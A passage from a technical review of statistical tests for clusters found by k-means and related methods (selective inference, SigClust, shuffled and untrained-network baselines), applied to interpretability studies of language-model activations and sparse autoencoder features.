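where nₖ and x̄ₖ are the size and average of cluster k, and x̄ is the average of all the rows. For fixed clusters, T has a χ distribution with (K − 1)p degrees of freedom. The test restricts this distribution to the values of T at which k-means would have made the same assignments. To find them, it moves all the clusters towards x̄ or away from it at the same time, and solves a quadratic inequality for every row, cluster and iteration. With 10,000 rows, 20 clusters and 50 iterations, there are about ten million inequalities, but k-means itself runs only once.

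When σ is unknown, the joint test divides the scatter between the clusters by the scatter inside them, as Yun and Barber's test does. Its null hypothesis becomes H0' for all the tested clusters together. This version also works for a single pair of clusters, so it can replace the thousands of reruns for k-means. But its p-values can be too small when the data have few columns. Yun and He therefore used 20 columns in their simulations of this version and left it out of their analysis of two penguin measurements.

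In simulations with 120 rows, the joint test had more power than pairwise tests with a Bonferroni correction when the differences were weak, and less when they were strong. The joint test adds up the evidence from all pairs, whereas Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value. If the joint test rejects, at least two clusters have different averages, but the test doesn't show which ones.

The penguin data show how much a poor choice of K can weaken the test. Yun and He split Adelie and Gentoo penguins into four clusters and averaged the joint test's p-value over 100 random starts. With the overall noise estimate, the average was 0.26, compared with 0.52 for Adelie penguins alone, so the test did not clearly detect a difference between the two species. This is probably because four clusters cannot match two species, and neighboring clusters can hardly move before the assignments change.

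### Picking the pair that looks most separate

Yun and He shrink the truncation set further to correct for the choice of a pair. If the researcher tested the two clusters furthest apart, they keep only the values at which those two would still be the furthest apart. The method also covers the closest pair, several of the furthest or closest pairs, and all pairs above or below a preset distance.

In simulations with 20 clusters and no true groups, a test that ignored how the pair of clusters was chosen gave p-values that were too small for the furthest pair and too large for the closest. Correcting for the choice therefore reduces power for the furthest pair and increases it for the closest. Ignoring the choice had only a minor effect with fewer clusters. For two pairs selected from ten clusters of penguins, the p-values with and without the correction were the same to two decimals.

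All these rules use distances between cluster averages. An interpretability researcher is more likely to pick two clusters because their texts seem to express different concepts, and there is no known test that conditions on this kind of choice. A Bonferroni correction over all pairs would account for it, and a permutation test can use the largest difference over all pairs as its statistic.

### Tests of one coordinate

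Biologists usually want to know which genes differ between two clusters of cells. The equivalent question for a network is which coordinates of the activation vector differ. For coordinate j, the null hypothesis is

H0ⱼ: μ̄ⱼ(A) = μ̄ⱼ(B),

the equal-means null for that coordinate alone.

The naive test fails here too. Suppose 10,000 rows are drawn from one isotropic Gaussian with 1,536 coordinates, and k-means splits them in half along a direction unrelated to the coordinate axes. The gap of 1.6σ between the means of the two halves is spread over all the coordinates, and a naive test would reject for about 39% of them, or roughly 600. The actual number would be higher, because k-means tends to split along directions in which the sample happens to be wide.

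Chen and Gao (2023) solve this for a known covariance Σ in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*. For fixed clusters of a and b rows, the difference dⱼ between their averages in coordinate j is Gaussian under H0ⱼ, with mean zero and variance Σⱼⱼ(1/a + 1/b). The method varies dⱼ and finds the values at which the algorithm returns the same clusters. Correlated coordinates must change together, so when dⱼ changes by t, the difference in coordinate k changes by t · Σⱼₖ/Σⱼⱼ. Everything else in the data stays fixed. The p-value comes from the Gaussian distribution restricted to those values of dⱼ. For k-means, the values must also reproduce every intermediate assignment. As in the known-σ test, rows in the same cluster may have different true means.

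In the simulations, 150 rows formed two groups that differed in only two of ten columns, and the clustering was set to return three clusters. For the other eight columns, the naive p-values were too small, increasingly so as the correlation between columns rose. The selective p-values were uniform for k-means and three kinds of linkage.

They then divided 833 immune cells of a single type into four clusters and compared 500 genes. Even after a correction that limits false discoveries to 20%, more than 60% of the genes differed significantly under the naive test, and almost none did under the selective test. On a mixture of four cell types, the two tests rejected the null hypothesis about equally often. This suggests that the selective test has reasonable power, but the covariance estimate came from the spread within the clusters, which tends to be too small.

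Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, propose three tests for a single coordinate. The first also tests H0ⱼ, but it moves only coordinate j, which is correct only if that coordinate is independent of the others. It works with any clustering algorithm because it simulates the alternative data sets. Its variance estimate, computed from the pooled rows of A and B, can be too low when there are other clusters. For example, if k-means cuts a one-dimensional Gaussian into three clusters, two neighbouring clusters together have only about 52% of the true variance. The accompanying R package, Hivert's *VALID Inference for Clusters Separation Testing*, uses this estimate by default but lets the user supply another value.

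The first test has little power when a third cluster lies between A and B, because A and B cannot move closer without changing the clustering. The second test therefore compares each pair of neighbouring clusters on the way from A to B and merges the p-values. For m neighbouring pairs, the merged p-value is e · log(m) times the harmonic mean of the individual p-values. For example, four pairs with p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give a merged p-value of 0.015. A rejection means that at least one neighbouring pair differs.

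The third is the dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. It doesn't require Gaussian data or a known noise level. If other clusters lie between A and B, their rows have to stay in the data, because removing them would create a gap. Hivert and colleagues report that all three tests control the error rate.

A gene has a name and often a known function, but a single coordinate of an activation vector usually has neither. A network can represent a concept as a direction across many coordinates, so a difference in coordinate 317 between two clusters explains little. The few coordinates with massive activations are an exception, but they mostly reflect a token's position or identity.

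Testing a direction chosen in advance, such as the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder feature, is usually more informative. K-means and the usual linkages depend only on distances, which do not change when the data are rotated. A researcher can therefore rotate the data so that the chosen direction becomes a coordinate axis, then apply Chen and Gao's single-coordinate test using the rotated covariance. But testing 16,000 features for each of 190 pairs of clusters would require about three million tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

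### Outlier removal and column selection

Miyata and colleagues extend the single-coordinate test to a pipeline, a fixed sequence of outlier removal, column selection and clustering. One example removes rows far from their nearest neighbours, selects columns by correlation and variance, and then runs k-means. The other uses DBSCAN, which forms clusters from dense regions, and removes outliers again within each cluster. The p-value is conditional on the removed rows, the selected columns and the final clusters.

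The model adds Gaussian noise to the original matrix, before any processing. The covariance must be known, but it can include correlations between rows. As before, the data move along a line with a single free number z, the difference in the tested coordinate. The method searches this line as follows:

1. Run the whole pipeline at one value of z.
2. For each step, calculate how far z can move before the result of that step changes.
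3. Take the range over which no step changes, and add it to the truncation set if the final result matches the observed one.
4. Jump just past the end of this range and repeat.

In simulations without groups (10,000 data sets per setting, with up to 250 rows and 20 columns), both pipelines kept the error rate within the 5% level. In real data from 200 immune cells of one type, the naive p-values for all six selected genes rounded to 0.000. The selective test raised four of them to between 0.05 and 0.60, but the other two remained at 0.000. Values that small are unlikely to arise by chance, so either these two genes really vary among such cells or the data violate the model.

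The method covers two ways of removing outliers, two ways of selecting columns and two clustering algorithms. Principal components are not among them.

### Clusters found by a neural encoder

*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network encoder to turn each row into a shorter vector, then clusters these vectors with k-means. The test compares the two clusters in one column of the original data, so the null hypothesis is again H0ⱼ. The method assumes that the original data has Gaussian noise with known covariance. The encoder must be fixed, meaning that its training data must be independent of the tested rows.

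The hard part is finding how the clusters change as the input moves along the line. The encoder consists of linear steps and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the encoder is linear in z, so the squared distances that k-means compares are quadratic in z, as they are without an encoder. The method calculates where the next unit switches and where the next k-means assignment changes, and moves past whichever comes first. It collects every range of z that gives the observed clusters, including ranges in which different units are active.

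An example with the inputs −3, −1, 4 and 6 shows how the encoder affects the p-value. The encoder has one ReLU unit, which turns the inputs into 0, 0, 4 and 6. Average linkage, used here because it needs less arithmetic than k-means, puts the first two in one cluster and the last two in the other. The cluster averages of the inputs are 7 apart. If the two input clusters move towards each other around their common centre, the second input reaches zero when the averages are 5 apart, and its encoded value is positive below that distance. The clusters stay the same until the averages are 3.67 apart, whereas without the encoder they would change at a distance of 4. With σ = 2, the p-value is 0.007 with the encoder and 0.010 without it.

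Mizui and colleagues simulated data without groups, with up to 500 rows or 1,000 columns, and encoders with 128 outputs. Over 10,000 trials per setting, the error rate stayed below 5%. They also tried a Bonferroni correction for every possible assignment of rows to clusters. With 200 rows and three clusters, there are 3²⁰⁰ assignments, a 96-digit number, so this correction has very little power.

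On real cells, they trained an encoder on one part of the data and tested 1,500 other cells.

| Cells in the tested data | Naive test, significant genes out of 1,000 | Selective test |
|---|---|---|
| One type, three clusters | 426 to 717 per pair | 34 to 99 per pair |
| Three types, three clusters | 452 to 732 per pair | 279 to 699 per pair |

If no genes differed, a valid test at the 5% level would still find about 50 per pair, so the selective results for a single cell type are not far from chance. The test also kept much of its ability to find differences between cell types, and collecting all the ranges of z was important for this. For one pair of clusters, the test found 639 genes, compared with 436 when it used only the range around the observed value.

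In a second data set, of 100 low-risk tumours and 100 genes, the selective test found 22 genes when K was two, but at most six for any pair of clusters when K was four. Mizui and colleagues caution that these counts do not show that the test is robust to too large a K. The decline could also mean that the test has less power when the clusters are small and close together. The counts are not corrected for the number of genes, pairs or values of K.

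In practice, the covariance must be estimated. The error rate stayed near 5% in simulations where the variance was estimated from the tested data, but those simulations contained no groups, which is the easiest case.

### Noise on the input when the input is text

Noise on the input is a reasonable model for measurements such as gene expression or the pixels of a photograph, whereas a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One could add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent these tokens in the first layer, but almost none of the resulting vectors would correspond to a token. The test would compare the observed clusters with clusters from inputs that no text can produce. The noise would also fail to describe the variation that matters, among texts of the same kind, because replacing a word swaps one vector for another instead of shifting it slightly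 at random.

The search along the line would also need new methods for language models, which are not linear between switching points because they contain attention and often smooth activation functions.

The approach fits better if the noise enters at the layer under study and the encoder is a sparse autoencoder. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes its input with one linear step followed by ReLU units, and the method can trace this kind of network. A researcher could cluster tokens by their feature activations and test whether the clusters differ along a fixed direction in the original activation vectors. The Gaussian assumption would then apply to those dense vectors, so the exact zeros in the feature activations would cause no problem. The autoencoder's training text would have to be independent of the tested text.

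With 10,000 tokens and 16,000 features, the search would have to track up to 160 million units, compared with about one million in the largest experiment by Mizui and colleagues.

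## Tests against shuffled, simulated and untrained baselines

A researcher can also account for the clustering by repeating the whole analysis on data that contain no groups. This works with any clustering algorithm:

1. Choose a statistic for the strength of the clustering, such as the share of the scatter that lies between the clusters.
2. Create many baseline data sets for which the null hypothesis is true.
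3. Run every step of the analysis on each one, including the clustering, and compute the statistic.
4. Compare the observed value with the baseline values.

If b of N baseline data sets give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). This comparison includes every baseline data set, unlike a selective p-value, which compares the data only with data sets that give the same clusters. That restriction is unnecessary here because the null hypothesis is about the data as a whole and doesn't depend on which clusters are found. For the same reason, a rejection doesn't show which clusters differ.

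What a rejection means depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | Unknown covariance | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from one fitted Gaussian | mean and covariance | every other aspect of the shape | estimated from the data | the data do not follow one Gaussian |
| Entries shuffled within each column | distribution of each column | all dependence between columns | correlations set to zero | some columns depend on each other |
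| Shuffled labels | values and cluster sizes | link between labels and values | not needed | labels and values are related |
| Untrained network | text and architecture | everything learned in training | that of the untrained network | training changed the clustering |

### Simulating from one fitted Gaussian

SigClust, which Yufeng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies this procedure to k-means with two clusters. Its null hypothesis is that all rows come from a single Gaussian with any mean and covariance. Its statistic, the cluster index, is the scatter within the two clusters divided by the total scatter, so a low index means compact clusters. The test fits a Gaussian to the data, simulates hundreds or thousands of data sets from it, splits each with k-means, and reports the share of simulated indices below the observed one.

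Shifting or rotating the data does not change the index. The simulation therefore needs only the variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₚ of the covariance matrix. For 1,536 coordinates, this reduces the number of unknown values from about 1.2 million to 1,536. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, derive the index to expect from a large sample of one Gaussian:

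1 − (2/π) · λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λₚ).

Like the overall noise estimate, the fitted covariance includes the distance between real groups, so the test can detect the groups only from the shape of the data. In one dimension, the separation between the two clusters accounts for 86% of the scatter when two equal groups are 5σ apart, but only 68% when they are 2σ apart. In a small sample, 68% is hard to distinguish from the 64% for a single Gaussian.

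SigClust can also reject its null when the data has no clusters. Huang and colleagues confirm that this happens when points fill a disc evenly. A cut through the middle of the disc puts 36% of the scatter between the halves, compared with 32% for a round Gaussian cloud. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) avoids this problem by comparing the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be Gaussian.

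A single Gaussian can contain a useful division. Huang and colleagues applied SigClust to pairs of breast cancer subtypes, using the subtype labels to compute the index. For the subtypes LumA and LumB, the p-value was close to 1. They describe the two as one stretched Gaussian with a clinically important division inside it. The comparison also made a low p-value harder to get, because k-means finds the most compact split of each simulated data set, while the subtype labels need not be the most compact split of the real data.

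### Covariance estimates with few rows

The eigenvalues are hard to estimate when there are fewer rows than columns. Huang and colleagues compared several estimates on simulated data with 100 rows and 1,000 columns. The sample estimate uses the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. Hard thresholding raises every eigenvalue below an estimated noise level to that level. Soft thresholding also subtracts a constant from the large eigenvalues, so that the total variance matches the sample's. The combined method simulates with both sets of eigenvalues and keeps the lower index each time.

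The table gives the number of rejections at the 5% level in 100 data sets without groups. All directions have variance 1, except for one wide direction in the first three rows.

| Variance of the widest direction | True covariance | Sample | Hard | Soft | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 7 | 0 | 58 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

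The formula for the index explains why hard thresholding fails completely in the first row. The wide direction has half of the total variance, so the expected index is 0.68. Hard thresholding raises about 900 eigenvalues from zero to the noise level, which inflates the total variance and raises the index of the simulated data to about 0.78. Every real data set then looks unusually well clustered.

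The sample estimate, by contrast, overestimates the largest eigenvalue, so the simulated data split into clusters too well and the p-values are too large. It never produced a false positive, but it missed real groups when the signal was weak.

The 19 rejections with the true covariance are surprising, because the test should then be exact. Huang and colleagues do not explain them. One possible cause is that k-means found better splits of the observed data than of the simulated data, for example because it used more starting points on the observed data. The test is exact only if both datasets go through identical steps.

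For activation vectors, a researcher can usually avoid this problem by collecting many more tokens than there are coordinates. Activation patterns of sparse autoencoder features are harder to handle because both thresholding methods use a median-based noise estimate, which is zero for such sparse data.

### Testing each split of a tree

In *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014) extend the test to every split in a hierarchical tree. For each split, they fit a Gaussian to the rows below it, simulate data sets of the same size, and cluster them with the same linkage. They mostly use Ward's linkage, which merges the two clusters whose union adds the least within-cluster scatter.

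The procedure starts at the top of the tree and continues below a split only if that split is significant. For a split of Nⱼ rows out of N, the significance level is

α · (Nⱼ − 1)/(N − 1).

If the covariance is known, the p-value for the top split of a single Gaussian is exactly uniform. The corrected levels then keep the probability of any false positive in the tree at or below α, if each tested set of rows is either one complete Gaussian group or a mixture of several.

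This condition matters because rows below a split are no longer a random sample. If the top split cuts a single Gaussian in half, neither half is Gaussian, so a further split can be significant even though there are no groups. In one dimension, the best split of a half-Gaussian puts 68% of its scatter between the two parts, compared with 64% for a complete Gaussian. With 1,000 rows, that difference is more than three standard deviations. Stopping at the first non-significant split usually prevents such tests. But when two real groups overlap, the significant split between them also cuts off part of each group, so the tests below it are run on incomplete Gaussians. The same problem arises if a researcher runs SigClust on only two of the many clusters that k-means returned.

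Kimes and colleagues report no false positives in simulations with 1,000 columns and a single Gaussian, across six settings with 100 data sets each. They also simulated three groups of 50 rows along a line, with neighbouring groups 12 standard deviations apart. Their method found all three groups in all 100 data sets when it reran Ward's clustering on the simulated data and compared cluster indices. It found all three in only 16 data sets when it used the standard SigClust test, which uses k-means, at each split.

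They then clustered 300 tumours of three cancer types by the expression of 500 genes. The top two splits separated the types almost perfectly and had p-values of 9 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. No split within a type was significant. They calculated these p-values by fitting a Gaussian curve to 1,000 simulated indices, so the exact values depend on how well that curve describes the far tail.

The same scheme works with other statistics. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) measures how distinguishable two clusters are and gets the measure's null distribution by clustering 5,000 samples from a single Gaussian.

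### Shuffling entries or labels

Shuffling does not require choosing a distribution. Independently shuffling the entries within each column preserves that column's exact zeros and heavy tails but removes the dependence between columns.

With this baseline, any correlation counts as evidence of structure. For example, in a single two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, k-means puts 51% of the scatter between its two clusters. Shuffling each column separately makes the cloud round and lowers the share to 32%, so the test rejects even though there is only one group. The test can also miss real groups. If two groups differ in only one column, shuffling preserves them because that column keeps its two peaks.

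Researchers can also shuffle each sparse autoencoder feature's activations separately across texts, so that each feature fires as often as before but independently of the others. Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that some features tend to fire together, which is expected when some texts contain code and others English prose.

Shuffling the labels preserves the data and the cluster sizes and breaks only the link between values and labels. It needs no covariance estimate. However, the labels must come from information other than the values being tested. If a clustering algorithm created the labels from those same values, label shuffling makes the same mistake as the naive test. In the example of one Gaussian split at its median, the observed gap is eight standard deviations above the shuffled average.

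Shuffles must also respect dependence in the data. If tokens from one document resemble each other, the researcher should shuffle whole documents.

### The lobes in "The Geometry of Concepts"

Li and colleagues used shuffled and random baselines in *The Geometry of Concepts*, which first appeared in 2024. They wanted to know whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. For each pair of features, they counted the blocks of text in which both fired (m₁₁), neither fired (m₀₀), or only one did (m₁₀ and m₀₁). From these counts they computed several measures of association, including the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

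φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √[(m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)].

Spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups items by their pairwise similarities, then divided the features into lobes.

One test compared these lobes with a separate clustering based on the angles between decoder directions. The researchers scored the agreement by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of labels helps predict the other, corrected for chance. They then shuffled the angle-based cluster labels and recomputed the score. The observed score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled values.

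In another test, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, then measured its accuracy on the other 20%. For the baseline, they replaced every decoder direction with a random unit vector. The observed accuracy was 74 standard deviations above this baseline.

Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "not a statistical fluke". Both tests show that a feature's firing is related to its direction, but neither baseline uses data with a single group.

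A single cloud of features can easily produce numbers of this size. Suppose 16,000 features follow one Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.5 between a score for how a feature fires and a score for where it points. If we split each score at its median, two thirds of the features fall on matching sides, compared with half by chance. The mutual information between the two splits is then about 1,300 standard deviations above the shuffled values, although the features form no separate groups.

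The same example gives only 42 standard deviations if one measures agreement by the share of matching features. Mutual information grows with the square of a weak association, so 954 and 74 are not on the same scale. Its values under shuffling are also strongly skewed, so the usual conversion from standard deviations to p-values does not apply.

The tendency of two features to fire together plausibly increases gradually with the similarity of their directions. In an appendix, Li and colleagues show that features with more similar directions have higher phi coefficients.

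"The Geometry of Concepts" also compares the decoder directions with a Gaussian. The eigenvalues of their covariance fall off roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. This rules out an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction, but a single stretched Gaussian could have the same eigenvalues. The paper then estimates how far the entropy of the directions, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. It interprets a large shortfall in the middle layers as strong clustering.

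This comparison comes closer to testing for a single group, but it has no p-value. The estimate uses distances between neighbouring points in 100 dimensions, where it can be badly biased even for Gaussian data. The printed formula for the Gaussian entropy is also missing a factor of one half before the sum of log eigenvalues. A fairer baseline would draw 16,000 points from the fitted Gaussian and apply the same estimator to them. SigClust could use the same simulated data.

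### Taking the maximum in every shuffle

Researchers often search thousands of features and report the one with the largest effect. A shuffled baseline accounts for this search if they repeat the search in every shuffle.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-1.7B introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They collected 1,633 introspective answers that used words such as "consciousness" or "reality", and 1,994 practical answers. For each of about 32,000 features, they calculated the difference in average activation between the two sets.

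The largest observed difference was 31.55. Each of 200 shuffles assigned the answers to pools at random, and the largest difference was recalculated each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The test compares the largest value across features with the largest value from each shuffle, because the maximum of many values is high even by chance. Among 32,000 independent Gaussian values, the largest is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so it would nearly always look significant against the distribution for one feature chosen in advance. Each shuffle keeps a text's activations together, which preserves the dependence between features, so no separate correction for it is needed.

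Researchers can use the same maxima to test every other feature. The feature that ranked first on the paper's combined score had a difference of only 11.87, which is still far above the shuffled maxima. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used raw differences for the test because standardised ones gave misleading results. Standardising divides by the spread across features, and shuffling makes that spread much smaller, so the standardised maxima were larger for shuffled labels than for real ones.

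The shuffles treat all answers as independent, although the model gave 100 answers to each question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a question's average would be 3.3 times as large as with independent answers. The shuffled maxima would then average about 5, still far below 31.55. Shuffling whole questions would avoid assuming that answers to the same question are independent.

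The shuffles also omit the selection of the words that define the first pool. The researchers chose these words by comparing introspective with practical answers, and they dropped two eligible words by hand. A complete baseline would choose the words again in every shuffle, but it could not repeat the manual choice. The omission probably matters little, because the first pool contains 82% of the introspective answers. The result is large enough that the null hypothesis is clearly false, but that hypothesis was only that no feature distinguishes philosophical answers from practical ones.

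The same approach works for clusters. A researcher who tries five measures of co-firing and keeps the one whose clusters best match the decoder directions should also try all five on every shuffle and keep the best. Li and colleagues reported their significance levels for the phi coefficient, which gave the best match of the five measures they tried. Their results are so extreme that this correction would hardly change the conclusion.

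### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the one under study but random weights. To use it as a baseline, a researcher runs it on the same texts, clusters its activations with the same settings, and compares the strength of the clustering in the two networks. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 untrained networks with different random weights. If the researcher clusters sparse autoencoder features, they must also train a separate autoencoder for each network.

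The untrained baseline keeps any structure that comes from the text. For example, every copy of a word enters the network as the same vector, so copies of a common word may form a cluster even when the weights are random. A test could correctly reject the common-mean null H0' for such clusters, even though they don't reflect anything the network has learned.

A difference between trained and untrained networks does not establish that the trained one has groups, because training also changes the covariance. Suppose each network's activations form a single Gaussian, and training raises the widest direction's share of the total variance from 1% to 20%. By the formula for the cluster index, the share of scatter between two k-means clusters then rises from 0.6% to 13%. To separate these effects, the researcher could first compare each network's activations with draws from a Gaussian fitted to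 them.

Researchers already use random weights to check other interpretability methods. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some explanations of network outputs persist when the weights are random, so those explanations cannot depend much on what the network learned.

### Why rejecting null examples is not enough

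*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, published in October 2026, examines what researchers can conclude when a test rejects examples that are known to be empty. It distinguishes two kinds of test. A descriptive test checks the property that made a candidate look interesting. A consequence test checks something else that should be true if the interpretation is correct. The paper reports three rates:

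- The null acceptance rate is the share of empty candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that pass it.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass the consequence test.

Null examples are necessary because a test that looks reasonable can accept candidates with no content. One experiment tested maps from one network's activations to another's. A descriptive test accepted a map if it predicted the second network's activations well or if the two networks had a high similarity score. That score does not depend on the map, so a randomly rotated map could pass. The test accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations on language models. A test that changed activations in one network and checked for matching effects in the other rejected all of them.

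The experiment on sparse autoencoder features shows why rejecting the null examples is not enough. The researchers trained autoencoders on two layers in each of two small Pythia language models. They linked each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the feature if that token was more than four times as frequent as usual. They tried four kinds of null feature in each layer, including random directions and scrambled features, and the test rejected all 16 cases.

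They then selected the 150 most strongly associated features from each layer and removed each feature's contribution from the network's activations. If a feature contributes specifically to predicting its token, removing it should harm predictions of that token more than other predictions. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a control feature with similar activity.

| Layer | Selected features supported | Control features supported |
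|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% |
| All four | 45% | 0.5% |

The association between feature and token is clearly informative, since the controls almost never passed. But the removal experiment supported fewer than half of the features that the descriptive test accepted, even though that test had rejected every null example.

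The other 55% may still be interpreted correctly. The researchers checked the removal test on directions that should affect a token's prediction. It detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but the check failed in the larger one. When the researchers instead activated features where they are normally inactive, the test supported 65%. There are also only 16 null examples. Even if they were independent, a test that accepts 17% of empty features would still reject all 16 of them 5% of the time.

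### Tests in recent interpretability studies

Recent studies use a variety of baselines, and most of them test something other than whether two clusters differ by more than chance.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares features with knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate the features' correlations but have no link to the outcome. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of one layer of Pythia-70M to find which ones help predict whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar fitted a regression model to the real features and their copies together, then selected each feature whose coefficient was sufficiently larger than its copy's. This gave 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

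The guarantee requires copies with the right joint distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian. Gaussian copies lack the many exact zeros found in sparse features, so the true false discovery rate could differ from 10%. He also concludes that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information.

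| Study | What the researchers grouped or selected | Baseline | Could a selective clustering test apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, lobes | features that fire together | shuffled labels, random directions | Not with current exact methods, which do not cover spectral clustering |
| Li and colleagues, differences between vectors | pairs of words or features, with k-means | none for the clusters | Yes, if no two pairs share a member and the noise is roughly Gaussian |
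| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | single features | shuffled pools, with the maximum | No, because there are no clusters |
| Enkhbayar | single features | Gaussian knockoffs | No, because there are no clusters |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | single features | null features, matched controls | No, because there are no clusters |

Selective tests for k-means would suit dense token vectors like those that *The SuperActivator Mechanism* sorts into 1,000 clusters, if the researcher sampled one token per text and compared only a few pairs of clusters. They would not suit the taxonomy in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, because its clusters come from training a sparse autoencoder, and no current selective test conditions on that training. Simulation is more practical there. The researcher could draw sentence activations from one fitted Gaussian, retrain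 the autoencoder on each simulated data set, and compare how well it reconstructs the real and simulated activations.
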